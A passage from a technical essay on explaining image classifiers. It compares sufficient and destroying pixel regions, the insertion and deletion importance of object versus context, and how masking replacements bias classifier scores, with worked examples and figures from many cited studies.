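| Sufficient set {A} | A | A |
| Sufficient set {B, C} | B | C |

A sufficient set and a destroying set must overlap. If they had nothing in common, removing the destroying set from the full picture would leave the sufficient set completely visible, which guarantees the answer "seal". But by definition, removing the destroying set changes that answer.

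Conversely, if we remove at least one patch from every minimal sufficient set, no sufficient set remains complete and the prediction fails. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the contrastive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and vice versa. They derive this from a 1980s result about diagnosing faults in systems.

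This explains the seals. If a picture has five sufficient regions that don't overlap, a region whose removal destroys the prediction has to include part of each one. It also follows that removing a single patch destroys the prediction exactly when that patch belongs to every minimal sufficient set.

Ignatiev and colleagues also listed all the explanations of both kinds for tree-based models on six datasets of tabular records, such as loan applications. Contrastive explanations were usually smaller, averaging between 1.4 and 3.6 features. We shouldn't expect the same from masked pictures, because a contrastive explanation can use the most damaging new value for each feature, while masking allows only one replacement value.

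The result holds under some conditions:

- The sufficient set must guarantee the class whatever happens to the other features, and both definitions must allow the same changes. The changes can be limited, however. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (2024) shows that the result survives when they have to stay within a given distance of the original.
- The destroying change may lead to any other class. The theorem doesn't cover the question "why seal and not otter?", where the new class is fixed.
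- Working out one collection from the other requires every minimal set, though the overlap itself holds for any single pair.

Image classifiers often fail the first condition if we test a region only against a blank background. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, show a photograph that a ResNet50 network labels "ladybug". A small region of the photograph gets the same label, but adding at most 20 more of its pixels changes the label to "eft", a young newt.

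A region that suffices for a prediction and a region whose removal destroys it can have no pixels in common. Suppose an image consists of three patches, a, b and c, and the model predicts "ladybug" from a alone, "eft" from a and b together, and "ladybug" from all three. Then {a} is sufficient for "ladybug", and {c} is destroying because removing c from the full image leaves a and b, which changes the prediction to "eft".

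A classifier is monotonic if adding more of the original picture to a sufficient region never changes the class. Kelly and Chockler prove that sufficient and destroying regions always overlap for monotonic classifiers, and note that image classifiers are not monotonic. Some methods assume monotonicity anyway. For example, *MiSS* (2026), which searches for minimal sufficient sets in three-dimensional point clouds, assumes that every set containing a sufficient one is also sufficient. The ladybug shows that this assumption isn't safe for photographs, whether or not it is for point clouds.

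### Sufficient, necessary and complete explanations

Kelly and Chockler use the theory of actual causality, which defines when one event caused another in terms of what would have happened otherwise. For a picture, the possible interventions are to mask a pixel or to leave it visible. They define several kinds of explanation, and each must be minimal:

| Explanation | Condition |
| --- | --- |
| Sufficient, single context | The region alone gives the original top class when a mask covers everything else |
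| Sufficient, multiple contexts | The region keeps the class in every one of a chosen set of masked pictures |
| Necessary | Masking the region in the full picture changes the top class |
| Complete | The region is both sufficient and necessary |
| 1-complete | The region is complete and has the same confidence as the full picture |

In the seal example, {A} is sufficient but not complete, because masking {A} leaves the other seal in the image. The complete explanations are {A, B} and {A, C}.

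Deciding whether a region meets one of these definitions is co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it in time polynomial in the number of pixels. Kelly and Chockler therefore use an approximation. They rank the pixels with ReX, then add pixels to a blank picture while masking the same pixels in the full one. They stop when the model assigns the original class to the first picture with enough confidence and no longer assigns it to the second.

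The experiments used ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T on about 4,000 ImageNet pictures and on the PascalVOC and ECSSD datasets. With the ReX ranking, sufficient regions averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4% of a 224 × 224 picture. The 1-complete regions averaged about 53% of the picture, with a standard deviation of 14,247 pixels, or 28% of the picture.

The 53% includes pixels that serve only to raise or lower the confidence, because a 1-complete region has to reproduce the original confidence to four decimal places. Kelly and Chockler call these adjustment pixels. The two figures therefore shouldn't be read as 4% to preserve the prediction and 53% to destroy it. In a photograph of a washbasin with an original confidence of 0.60, the sufficient region reached only 0.04, but that was enough to make "washbasin" the top class out of 1,000. A complete region reached 0.757. The 1-complete region covered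 82% of the picture, and the extra pixels brought the confidence back down to 0.60.

The size of a sufficient region also depends on the ranking that guides the search. With a ranking from LIME, the average was 14% instead of 4%. With Grad-CAM it was about 5% on ResNet50 but 61% on Swin-T. For 1-complete regions the three rankings gave similar results, between 53% and 59%.

The class predicted after masking a complete region can show what that region contributed. When Kelly and Chockler masked the complete region, which included the muzzle, in a picture of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 classified the picture as "guenon", another monkey. The region was necessary for telling one kind of monkey from another, but the rest of the picture was enough to recognise a monkey. For the washbasin, the predicted class after masking was "toilet seat".

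### What "necessary" means

Kelly and Chockler call a destroying region "necessary", which can mislead. {A, B} is necessary for "seal" in their sense because the classifier needs at least one of the two patches, not both.

*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines the necessity of a factor differently, as the share of cases with the given outcome in which the factor is present. In the seal example, there are eight ways to show or hide A, B and C, and five of them give "seal". A is visible in four of those five, so if all eight are equally likely, its necessity is 0.8.

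Watson and colleagues point out that one could also ask how often the outcome fails to occur when the factor is absent. The two questions are logically equivalent, but their probabilities can differ. Three of the four pictures without A fail to give "seal", so the answer here is 0.75. By Kelly and Chockler's definition, A isn't necessary, because removing it from the full picture doesn't change the prediction.

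The definitions do agree about {A, B}. Watson and colleagues count a set of factors as present when at least one of them is, and every picture classified as "seal" shows A or B, so the set's necessity is 1. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also treats sufficiency and necessity as matters of degree and scores each mask separately for each. When a paper calls a region "necessary", checking which pictures the researchers compared is therefore worthwhile.

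### Different networks, different regions

*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAMS, a mask-optimisation method that searches only for sufficient regions. It fills the rest of the picture with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. The mask has to keep the network's output close to the original even after random crops, rotations and colour changes to the edited picture, and a penalty keeps the mask small.

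They compared masks from a vision transformer, ViT-S/16, with masks from a convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. Overlap here is the area that two masks share divided by the area they cover together, and the quantity to preserve is the class probability:

| Masks compared | Overlap | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-S/16, different random seeds | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, different random seeds | 0.60 | 0.84 |
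| ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Repeated searches on one network agree much better than searches on different networks, so search noise alone doesn't explain the low overlap between the two networks. Trędowicz and colleagues also compared masks from a trained network with masks from the same network after randomising its weights. The correlation was 0.28, about the same as between the two trained networks, but the overlap was lower, at 0.04.

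Kelly and colleagues found a similar pattern with ReX. Their overlap measure, the Dice coefficient, averaged between 0.14 and 0.30 for pairs of architectures. An overlap of 0.13 in the table corresponds to a Dice coefficient of roughly 0.22, so two quite different search methods give comparable results.

Trędowicz and colleagues conclude that architectures rely on different evidence for the same prediction. The results support only the narrower claim that the smallest sufficient region differs between architectures. In a picture with several sufficient regions, two networks could make the same prediction from any of them and still differ in which one requires the fewest pixels. In a picture of a basket of strawberries, the region SEAMS finds usually covers only one or a few of them, because those are enough. Showing each network the region found for the other would test the conclusion more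 directly.

### Limits on sufficient explanations

In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) ask when sufficient explanations can exist. They count an explanation as sufficient only if every input that contains it gets the same label. This can be impossible for text. For example, if a classifier labels "great" as positive and "not great" as negative, no part of "great" can be a sufficient explanation, not even the whole word, because "not great" contains it too. They call such an input a co-bound, and prove that a method can give sufficient explanations for every input exactly when there are no co-bounds.

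Nine of ten datasets of molecules, proteins and text contained co-bounds. Photographs of a fixed size do not have this problem, because no complete photograph contains a different one. The whole photograph is therefore always a sufficient, though not useful, explanation.

Weinbauer and colleagues also study a weaker requirement, deletion sufficiency, which is closer to what people do with images. It considers only inputs made by deleting parts of the original, and the class must stay the same however much we delete outside the region. In the three-patch ladybug example, {a} fails because a and b together give "eft". The overlap proof needs only this requirement, because it uses only a picture that lies between the sufficient region and the full image. A deletion-sufficient region therefore overlaps every destroying region, even if the classifier is not monotonic elsewhere.

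This requirement is hard to check because a region covering 10 of 49 patches can be combined with the other 39 in 2^39, or about 550 billion, ways. Kelly and Chockler's algorithm approximates such a requirement by testing only the pictures along its ranking.

Deletion-sufficient explanations always exist, because the whole input is one, but they can be uninformative. Weinbauer and colleagues give the example of classifying networks of nodes and links by whether they contain a loop. Deleting parts of a loop-free network never creates a loop, so a single node is a deletion-sufficient explanation for "no loop". Similarly, Kelly and Chockler note that if a fully masked picture already gets the original class, the explanation is the empty set. Checking the class of the fully masked picture before reporting a very small region can catch this problem.

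### Tiny regions that no person would recognise

A small sufficient region may make no sense to a person. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found that networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs, still made confident predictions with 95% of the picture masked. People could not make out any meaningful feature in the remaining 51 or so pixels. Such regions could be artefacts of the search that reveal little about how the classifier treats ordinary photographs. Kelly and colleagues accept part of this objection, acknowledging that virtually every picture ReX creates is unlike the training data, and they suggest that very small regions may be a sign of overfitting.

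Smooth masks, random replacements and the cropping test reduce the risk that the mask itself creates the pattern. They don't help if the pattern is already in the photograph, but in that case it may be real evidence. Carter and colleagues found that pixels near the border of ImageNet pictures were enough to train a classifier as well as to test it, so these pixels carry information about the class that generalizes to new pictures. They contrast these unaltered pixels with adversarial examples, which need altered ones.

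Ignatiev and colleagues found a similar case with a tree-based model that distinguishes real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real "6", changing a single pixel at the edge of the picture was often enough to change the answer. The generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edge, which real digits rarely have, so the model was relying on an actual defect in the fake images.

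Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, argue that an audit should expose implausible evidence, because the people responsible for a classifier need to know if a small change with no medical meaning turns "healthy" into "diseased". They also report, citing earlier work, that ReX regions almost always lie inside or overlap the object that a person outlined. This is weaker support than it sounds, because a region can overlap the object and still get most of its effect from something other than the object.

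The audit argument is convincing but limited. A tiny sufficient region proves that the classifier will give this answer from that region alone, and if the region is meaningless to people, that is a fault worth finding. Carter and colleagues report that combining several networks, or hiding random parts of the input, can help reduce this fault. But a sufficient region doesn't necessarily matter in the full photograph. The seal's face has a high insertion importance, yet its deletion importance may be close to zero while the other seals remain visible. Finding out whether the full prediction depends on a strange patch of pixels also requires deleting that patch from the full photograph.

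## Whether context matters more when removed than when inserted

For a classifier that names objects, context is an obvious group of pixels to test by both removal and insertion. It seems natural to expect context to matter more when it is removed. Open sea alone is weak evidence for a duck, since it could just as well surround a ship, but a duck cut out of its surroundings may be harder to recognise.

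We can state this claim in two ways. Let O be the object's pixels and C the context. The absolute version says that the context's deletion importance is larger than its insertion importance:

$$v(N) - v(O) > v(C) - v(\varnothing)$$

The ratio version adds that the ratio of removal importance to insertion importance is larger for the context than for the object. Only this version can single out the context, because the gap, removal importance minus insertion importance, is always the same for the context and the object. If each part raises the score on its own, the ratio version holds when the gap is positive and the context alone raises the score less than the object alone.

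Evidence from methods that pick out important patches one at a time seems to contradict the claim. The other kind of evidence comes from measuring accuracy on pictures with the whole object or the whole context removed.

### Choosing patches one at a time

Sumiyasu and colleagues developed MoXI (Model eXplanation by Interactions), which makes one map by inserting patches and another by deleting them. The insertion algorithm works like this:

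1. Start with an empty picture.
2. Try adding each remaining patch in turn, and run the classifier on each result.
3. Keep the patch that gives the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the classifier gives the correct class.

The deletion algorithm starts with the full picture. At each step it tries masking each remaining patch, masks the one whose removal gives the lowest score, and stops when the classifier misclassifies the picture. Both algorithms are greedy, meaning they never reconsider an earlier choice, so they may miss the best group of patches.

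The first patch inserted is the one with the highest v({b}) − v(∅), which is the insertion importance of a single patch. Sumiyasu and colleagues call this its self-context Shapley value. Once the first patch b₁ is in place, the algorithm picks the patch b with the highest value of

$$\big[v(\{b\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \big[v(\{b_1, b\}) - v(\{b_1\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)\big]$$

The second bracket is the self-context interaction between the two patches. If b repeats what b₁ shows, this interaction is negative and cancels much of the first bracket. The algorithm therefore tends to select a patch that shows something new rather than a second patch of the duck's feathers.

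The deletion algorithm uses full-context terms, which compare pictures that are complete except for one or two patches. The first patch it removes has the highest deletion importance, v(N) − v(N∖{b}). After removing b₁, the further drop from removing b is

$$\big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{b\})\big] - \big[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{b_1\}) - v(N \setminus \{b\}) + v(N \setminus \{b_1, b\})\big]$$

Sumiyasu and colleagues arrange the terms differently, but the choice of patch is the same. The second bracket is again an interaction, but now we subtract it, so redundancy with the patches already chosen counts against a patch in insertion and for it in deletion. When deleting, the algorithm has to remove the backup evidence too, as with the seals, and the best backup for one part of a duck is often another part of the same duck.

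Sumiyasu and colleagues tested insertion with an image version of their task of summing distinct numbers. Each image contained four handwritten digits, with the largest appearing twice. When two or three digits were visible, choosing them with MoXI gave higher accuracy than choosing them by their individual importance, as we would expect if MoXI avoids the duplicate.

Their main experiment used ViT-T, a small vision transformer, and 1,000 ImageNet pictures, one from each class, all of which the network classified correctly. They divided each picture into 14 × 14 patches and masked a patch by dropping it from the transformer's input. These are the accuracies after inserting or hiding the patches that each method ranked highest:

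| Method | 4% of the picture shown | 10% of the picture hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MoXI | 90% | 16% |
| Shapley value | 25% | – |
| Attention rollout, which traces the transformer's attention weights | 4% | about 79% |
| Grad-CAM | 2% | about 79% |

On a grid of 196 patches, 4% is about eight patches and 10% is about 20. Results for another transformer, DeiT-T, and for ResNet-18 were similar. MoXI has an advantage in this comparison because it ranks patches separately for each direction, while the other methods use one ranking for both. It also chooses patches by running the classifier on much the same pictures that the test uses.

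In MoXI's example of a duck on the sea, the insertion map includes patches of both the duck and the water, while the deletion map covers only the duck. Other example pictures show the same pattern. Taken at face value, this is the opposite of the claim that context matters more when removed than when inserted.

*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2024) reports a similar pattern for object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name its class. The paper's method, VX-CODE, also adds or removes patches greedily. It scores each partial picture by how closely the detector's output matches the original detection in box position and class probabilities. In a surfing photograph, insertion selects the surfboard and the sea around it, while deletion selects only the surfboard.

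Insertion searches for the least information that produces the detection, which may be part of the object plus some background. Deletion searches for whatever lowers the score most, which is usually the object.

The background highlighted in these insertion maps can be evidence that the detector actually uses. Yamauchi and colleagues trained a detector on images, 70% of which had a small square marker just outside the object's box, so that the detector would learn to rely on the marker. For an aeroplane, VX-CODE's insertion map highlighted both the aeroplane and the marker.

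### Why these maps don't measure the whole context

A small example shows how the maps can point one way and the importances the other. Suppose a picture of a duck has three patches, the head, the body and the sea, with these (invented) scores:

| What the picture keeps | Score |
| --- | --- |
| nothing | 0.00 |
| sea | 0.05 |
| body | 0.20 |
| head | 0.40 |
| body and sea | 0.30 |
| head and body | 0.50 |
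| head and sea | 0.70 |
| everything | 0.80 |

Insertion picks the head first, with a score of 0.40. It then picks the sea, because the head and sea together score 0.70 and the head and body only 0.50. Deletion also starts with the head, because removing it leaves a score of 0.30. It then removes the body, which leaves 0.05, because removing the sea instead would leave 0.20. With two patches each, the insertion map shows the head and sea, and the deletion map shows the head and body.

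But the sea, which is the whole context here, has an insertion importance of 0.05 and a deletion importance of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Its deletion importance is six times its insertion importance, even though it appears only in the insertion map.

This is because the insertion algorithm chose the sea for its gain of 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 with the head already in place, not for its insertion importance, which is measured against an empty picture. The algorithm uses insertion importance to choose only the first patch in a run. It chooses each later patch by the gain from adding it to the patches already there. If those are mostly patches of the object, a background patch gets credit for its synergy with the object.

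A second problem is that MoXI inserts or removes only a few patches. In a sample of 100 pictures, its runs had a median of six steps for insertion and ten for deletion. If the sea fills 150 patches, removing ten leaves 140 that carry much the same information, so no single patch of sea is worth removing early. Removing all 150 might still have a large effect, but the algorithm stops long before that point.

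Where a run stops also affects the map. Sumiyasu and colleagues note that insertion sometimes stops very early, when the correct class is ahead but has a low score. Adding more patches can then change the predicted class several times, so they suggest requiring a minimum confidence before stopping. Yamauchi and colleagues found that the number of patches chosen per step matters too. For a mug, VX-CODE missed the rim and handle when it chose one patch at a time, but found them early when it chose two or three.

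These maps can help find a few patches that together produce or destroy a prediction. To compare how much the whole context matters when inserted and when removed, we have to insert all of it and remove all of it.

### Measuring the whole context

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) introduced ImageNet-OOC1k, a benchmark that separates objects from their backgrounds. They cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and placed them on black, white or random-noise backgrounds. For the context-only pictures, they removed the object from 1,137 photographs and filled the hole using an inpainting network, which generates plausible content for missing regions. They kept only the backgrounds that passed a visual check.

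If a is a network's accuracy on the original pictures, the results are:

| What the picture keeps | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| object and context | a |
| object only | a minus about 12–16 points |
| context only | 13.3%, averaged over six networks |
| nothing | about 0.1% |

The last row is chance accuracy. The blank pictures are identical, so a network predicts the same class for each, and with 1,000 equally common classes that prediction is correct for 1 picture in 1,000.

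Removing the context therefore loses about 12–16 percentage points, and inserting it gains about 13. The average gap is between −1 and +3 points, so the context matters about equally whether it is removed or inserted.

We can't tell from these figures whether the gap is slightly positive or slightly negative. Removed context becomes a plain fill, while removed objects become painted scenery. The pictures may also differ, since the benchmark has 12,321 object cut-outs but only 1,137 backgrounds. Either difference could easily change the result by a few points.

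Accuracy also counts only the network's first answer, so it misses some of what the context contributes. The context often indicates roughly the right kind of object without identifying it. When the networks got a background-only picture wrong, about 25% of their answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the correct one, compared with 2.9% expected by chance. The best of the 35 networks tested had the correct class in their top five answers for about 40% of background-only pictures.

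*Object Recognition with and without Objects* (Zhu, Xie and Yuille, 2016) tested AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The network got 58.2% right with the full picture, 50.7% with only the object's bounding box, and 3.8% with the box blacked out.

The other set uses ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) created for *Noise or Signal* by grouping ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle. A ResNet-50 they trained on these classes classified 43.6% of background-only pictures correctly, where chance is 11.1%. In *Lost in Context*, Adhikari and Mopuri (2024) tested a ResNet-50 trained on the same nine classes. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% to 84.5% when they blacked out the context.

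Here are the context's two importances in percentage points of accuracy:

| Network | Source | Context removed | Context inserted | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet, 1,000 classes | Zhu and colleagues | 7.5 | 3.7 | +3.7 |
| Recent networks, 1,000 classes | Bersch and colleagues | 12–16 | 13.2 | −1 to +3 |
| ResNet-50, nine classes | Adhikari and Mopuri; Xiao and colleagues | 11.3 | 32.5 | −21 |

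Both versions of the claim hold for AlexNet. Context matters twice as much when removed as when inserted, while the object matters only 1.07 times as much (54.4 points against 50.6). The claim is wrong for the nine-class network, where context matters almost three times as much when inserted as when removed.

The nine-class row combines two studies, so it is only approximate. Adhikari and Mopuri used only pictures in which context filled more than 30% of the area. Xiao and colleagues removed the object's whole bounding box and filled it with a repeated strip of background, which can reveal the object's size and shape. They found that a network trained only on objects against black classified about 23% of background-only pictures correctly, about 12 points above chance. Subtracting those 12 points from the context's insertion importance still leaves 20.5, well above 11.3.

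Architecture doesn't explain the difference. A ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes lost 7.8 points of accuracy on ImageNet-9 when the context was removed, and scored 17.8% on the background alone. We don't know its accuracy on a blank picture, because it might predict a class outside the nine groups. If it scores 11.1% on a blank picture, the gap is about +1 point, and if it scores zero, the gap is −10. Either way, the gap is much less negative than for the network trained on nine classes.

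One possible explanation is that the sea is enough to suggest "fish" but not to tell a thousand classes apart. If so, context could work alone when classes are coarse but would depend more on the object when they are fine. However, when Xiao and colleagues trained networks on 144 classes instead of nine, a related measure of background reliance fell by only 2.3 points, and more training data barely changed it. They leave open why networks trained on the full ImageNet rely less on backgrounds.

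Insertion importance also depends on what the network has learned to use. AlexNet classified 3.8% of images correctly from their backgrounds after ordinary training, but 14.4% when Zhu and colleagues trained it on backgrounds alone. The backgrounds therefore contained much more information about the class than the ordinarily trained network was using.

### How an average can hide large gaps

An average gap close to zero doesn't mean that insertion and deletion agree for individual pictures. Suppose that 100 pictures give accuracies of 80% in full, 66% with only the object, 13% with only the context and 0% when blank. The average gap is 80 − 66 − 13 + 0 = 1 point. At least two very different collections of pictures fit these figures:

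| What gives the right answer | Gap for each picture | Collection A | Collection B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the object alone or the full picture | 0 | 66 | 53 |
| the context alone or the full picture | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| only the full picture | +1 | 1 | 14 |
| the object alone, the context alone or the full picture | −1 | 0 | 13 |
| none of these | 0 | 20 | 20 |

In collection A, insertion and deletion disagree for one picture. In collection B they disagree for 27, but 14 positive gaps and 13 negative ones almost cancel. We can't use the four averages to determine which collection we have, so we need to know how the classifier does on all four versions of each picture.

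Xiao and colleagues come close to this by sorting pictures according to whether a network correctly classifies the full picture, the object alone and the background alone. Their networks needed the background to answer correctly in about 35% of pictures. This group includes pictures for which the background alone was enough and pictures that required both parts. If the network gets a blank picture wrong, the gap is 0 for the first kind and +1 for the second.

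Their categories also include the rare pictures in which the background makes the network answer wrongly. The network is right when shown the object alone but wrong when shown the full picture. Removing the context helps, so the context's deletion importance is −1. The gap is then −1 if the network is wrong when shown the context alone, and −2 if it is right.

The 35% figure probably overstates the loss from simply removing context. To test the object alone, Xiao and colleagues pasted it onto a background from a randomly chosen class, which can mislead the network as well as deprive it of the original context. Adhikari and Mopuri found that a ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet got 88.1% with a black background but 83.8% with a random one.

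In a related experiment, Bersch and colleagues pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 backgrounds and found that the results varied between scenes. On average, accuracy was 14.5 points lower on the backgrounds least related to the object than on those most related. But for 76 of the backgrounds, accuracy stayed flat or tended to rise as the object became less related to the scene. Nature scenes mostly showed the expected decline, while the exceptions were more often places such as rooms and roads. This is another case where an average describes many individual scenes badly, although the experiment measures the effect of a mismatched context rather than the insertion–deletion gap.

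### Small objects depend more on context

The loss from removing context depends heavily on the object's size. Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, studied object retrieval, where a network turns each object into a list of numbers and a search finds the most similar object in other pictures. They used only the network's features inside the object's outline, but these features still changed when grey replaced everything outside it, because the network had already mixed in information from the surroundings.

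They tested ten networks, each of which searched about 845,000 objects for one in the same category as the query. DINOv2-G, the best of them, found one for 88.2% of queries when given the full picture and 59.3% when given only the object, so it kept 67% of its accuracy. The most context-dependent network kept 28%. Without its surroundings, a frisbee matched a cake and a toaster matched a remote control.

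They then divided the objects into three equal groups by size:

| Object size | Accuracy kept without context, average of ten networks |
| --- | --- |
| smallest third | 20% |
| middle third | 42% |
| largest third | 80% |

Removing the context broke between 4 and 52 times as many searches as it fixed, depending on the network. Some of this damage comes from the grey fill rather than the missing context. When a search failed, the object's features had usually become more like those of objects on plain backgrounds, and a third of the failed searches matched a kite, which people usually photograph against empty sky. But the grey fill doesn't explain all of the damage, because pasting the object into a different real scene did at least as much harm for eight of the ten networks.

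Meivar and Avidan point out that the share of accuracy kept can make a weak network look better than it is. One network kept 57% of its accuracy, but that accuracy was only 24.1% to begin with. The result also depends on the task. DINOv2-G kept 98% of its accuracy when the task was to find the same individual object rather than any object of the same category.

The experiment measures only removal, so it can't show that the gap is larger for small objects. Context might also be more informative on its own when the object is small, because there is more of it. The AlexNet that Zhu and colleagues trained on backgrounds was more accurate when the object took up less of the picture. Measuring how the gap changes with size would also require testing the small objects' backgrounds alone.

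Size may also explain a result that seems to conflict with these. In *Probing Conceptual Understanding of Large Visual-Language Models*, Schiappa, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) removed the backgrounds from COCO photographs of everyday scenes and tested ten models that match pictures with text. They concluded that the models mostly don't use context to recognise objects. But their single-object test left out pictures in which the object was very small, and Meivar and Avidan found the largest losses for small objects. Schiappa, Abdullah and colleagues also compared each result with the effect of placing a patch of the same fill on the background, which separates the loss of context from a general sensitivity to editing.

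Ordinary saliency maps don't measure the importance of context well, although they would be easier to use. Adhikari and Mopuri made maps with five methods and calculated what share of each map's total importance fell outside the object. The share stayed fairly stable when they changed the background, even though accuracy fell by as much as 24 points. It also hardly differed between large and small objects. Even plain black backgrounds, which contain no information about the scene, received more importance than they expected.

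### When context outweighs the object or gets in the way

The ratio version of the claim assumes that the object contributes more on its own than the context does. This holds for the classification results above, but Kayhan and van Gemert (2022) found an exception in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*. They blacked out either the object's bounding box or everything outside it in COCO photographs. YOLOv3, a detector that processes the whole picture at once, did 4.7% better with the object hidden than with the context hidden.

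If its gap is positive, the ratio is larger for the object than for the context, which reverses the ratio version. However, the black box may have helped, because it still shows the object's position and size. YOLOv3 was 3.5% better at identifying television screens when they were hidden, perhaps because a black rectangle looks much like a television that is switched off.

Removing a single context object sometimes lowers a classifier's score for an object more than removing the object itself. In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) used an inpainting network to remove one object at a time from COCO photographs. They compared the "keyboard" score of a picture without its keyboard with the scores of pictures that kept the keyboard but lost another object, such as the monitor. A classifier that relies mainly on the keyboard should give the picture without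 it the lowest score.

Averaged over all classes, at least one context object had higher deletion importance than the object the classifier was supposed to recognise in 34% of cases, meaning that removing it lowered the score more. In 24% of cases, even the average score after removing a context object was lower than the score after removing the object itself. Shetty and colleagues reduced these figures to 25% and 14% by training the classifier on edited pictures and penalising it when it scored a picture without the object higher than one without a context object.

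In other cases, removing the context helps. YOLOv3 recognised cats, beds and giraffes better with everything else blacked out, and Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then classifies them, did 2% better on sinks. For these classes, the context has negative deletion importance. But Faster R-CNN lost 61% on bottles without context, and YOLOv3 lost more than 65% on baseball gloves, handbags and books.

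Both detectors did best with about 100 pixels of context on each side of the object, and about three-quarters of the classes did better with some of the context than with all of it. Testing the whole context as one group can therefore combine an area near the object that improves detection with one further away that worsens it.

Kayhan and van Gemert also built an artificial task in which a network had to tell pullovers from shirts while other clothes filled the rest of the picture. When the surrounding clothes always matched the class, the network that processed the whole picture reached 100% accuracy. Swapping the surroundings between the two classes reduced its accuracy to 0%, although the pullover or shirt was still fully visible. This network behaved like the classifier that recognises polar bears only by the snow, for which the claim fails because context matters equally when removed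 and when inserted.

### When the claim holds

Context matters more when removed than when inserted if the classifier often needs the object and context together, and the context alone is seldom enough. This is true of AlexNet but not of the ResNet-50 trained on nine broad classes, which can often guess the class from the background and can usually recognise the object without the background. For recent networks with 1,000 classes, the average difference is too small to settle the question, because the experiments replaced objects and backgrounds in different ways.

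The claim should therefore be tested on a particular classifier and set of pictures, not assumed for classifiers in general. A fair test would run the classifier on all four versions of each picture, using the same replacement, then report the average gap and how many pictures have positive and negative gaps. It should also report results separately for small and large objects, since the effect of removing context differs so much between them.

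## How the replacement for removed pixels changes the answer

Using the same replacement for all four versions of a picture makes them comparable, but the replacement itself can still affect the score. A classifier trained on whole photographs has had little training on pictures with grey holes, so its score may fall because of the hole rather than what it hides. Part of the insertion–deletion gap may therefore come from how we remove pixels.

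Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a network that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Researchers call this distortion missingness bias. One way to measure it is to compare how often the network predicts each class with and without masking, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. If a network answers "tumor" for half of the original scans but only 10% of the masked ones, the bias is

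$$0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

Some of this may not be distortion. Completely masked scans are identical, so a network gives them all the same answer, which makes the measure high even if the network handles missing pixels sensibly.

### Nearly full and nearly empty pictures

If a group covers 10% of a picture, deletion compares the full photograph with one that is 90% intact, while insertion compares an empty picture with one that is 90% empty. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, measured how unusual such pictures are for a ResNet50 by their distance to the nearest training picture in the network's internal features. On average, 80% of the area under the insertion curve came from pictures far from the training data, while most of the area under the deletion curve came from pictures close to it.

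This difference in distance doesn't by itself create a gap. Suppose that masking a fraction m of the picture lowers the score by d(m) just because the result looks strange, whatever the hidden pixels showed. For a group that fills a fraction s of the picture, the gap then contains an extra term:

$$d(s) + d(1-s) - d(1)$$

Here are three possible penalties for a group that covers 10% of the picture:

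| How the penalty grows | 10% masked | 90% masked | All masked | Extra gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| in proportion to the masked area | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0 |
| mostly with the first few patches | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.30 | +0.14 |
| mostly with the last few patches | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.10 |

So a network whose output changes a lot at the first grey patch appears to show synergy, and one whose output changes little when a few patches are missing appears to show redundancy, even if neither network combines the group with the rest of the picture.

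Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, compared two ResNet50 networks that had been trained differently. When they filled random segments with the dataset's average colour, the standard network lost confidence much faster. The other network, whose training included heavily altered pictures, still confidently predicted the right class when much of the picture was missing. The same fill could therefore raise the gap in one network and lower it in the other.

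Sridhar and colleagues also find that the bias depends strongly on how much of the picture is masked, and recommend a separate correction for each level of masking. Each correction is a small linear layer that adjusts the raw class scores and leaves the network unchanged. They fit the layer so that the prediction for a masked picture matches the class predicted for the original. This reduced the bias and improved LIME and SHAP explanations. It is less suitable for measuring the gap, because the four scores would pass through different corrections, and because each correction is fitted to keep the original class even when the mask has hidden real evidence for it.

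### What each replacement leaves behind or adds

Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, filled the outline of the bird in 1,000 ImageNet pictures in four ways. An Inception-v3 network still gave the right class for some of them:

| What fills the bird's outline | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| the original bird | 92.3% |
| a blurred copy of the bird | 26.4% |
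| grey | 13.3% |
| generated background | 8.9% |
| noise | 4.4% |

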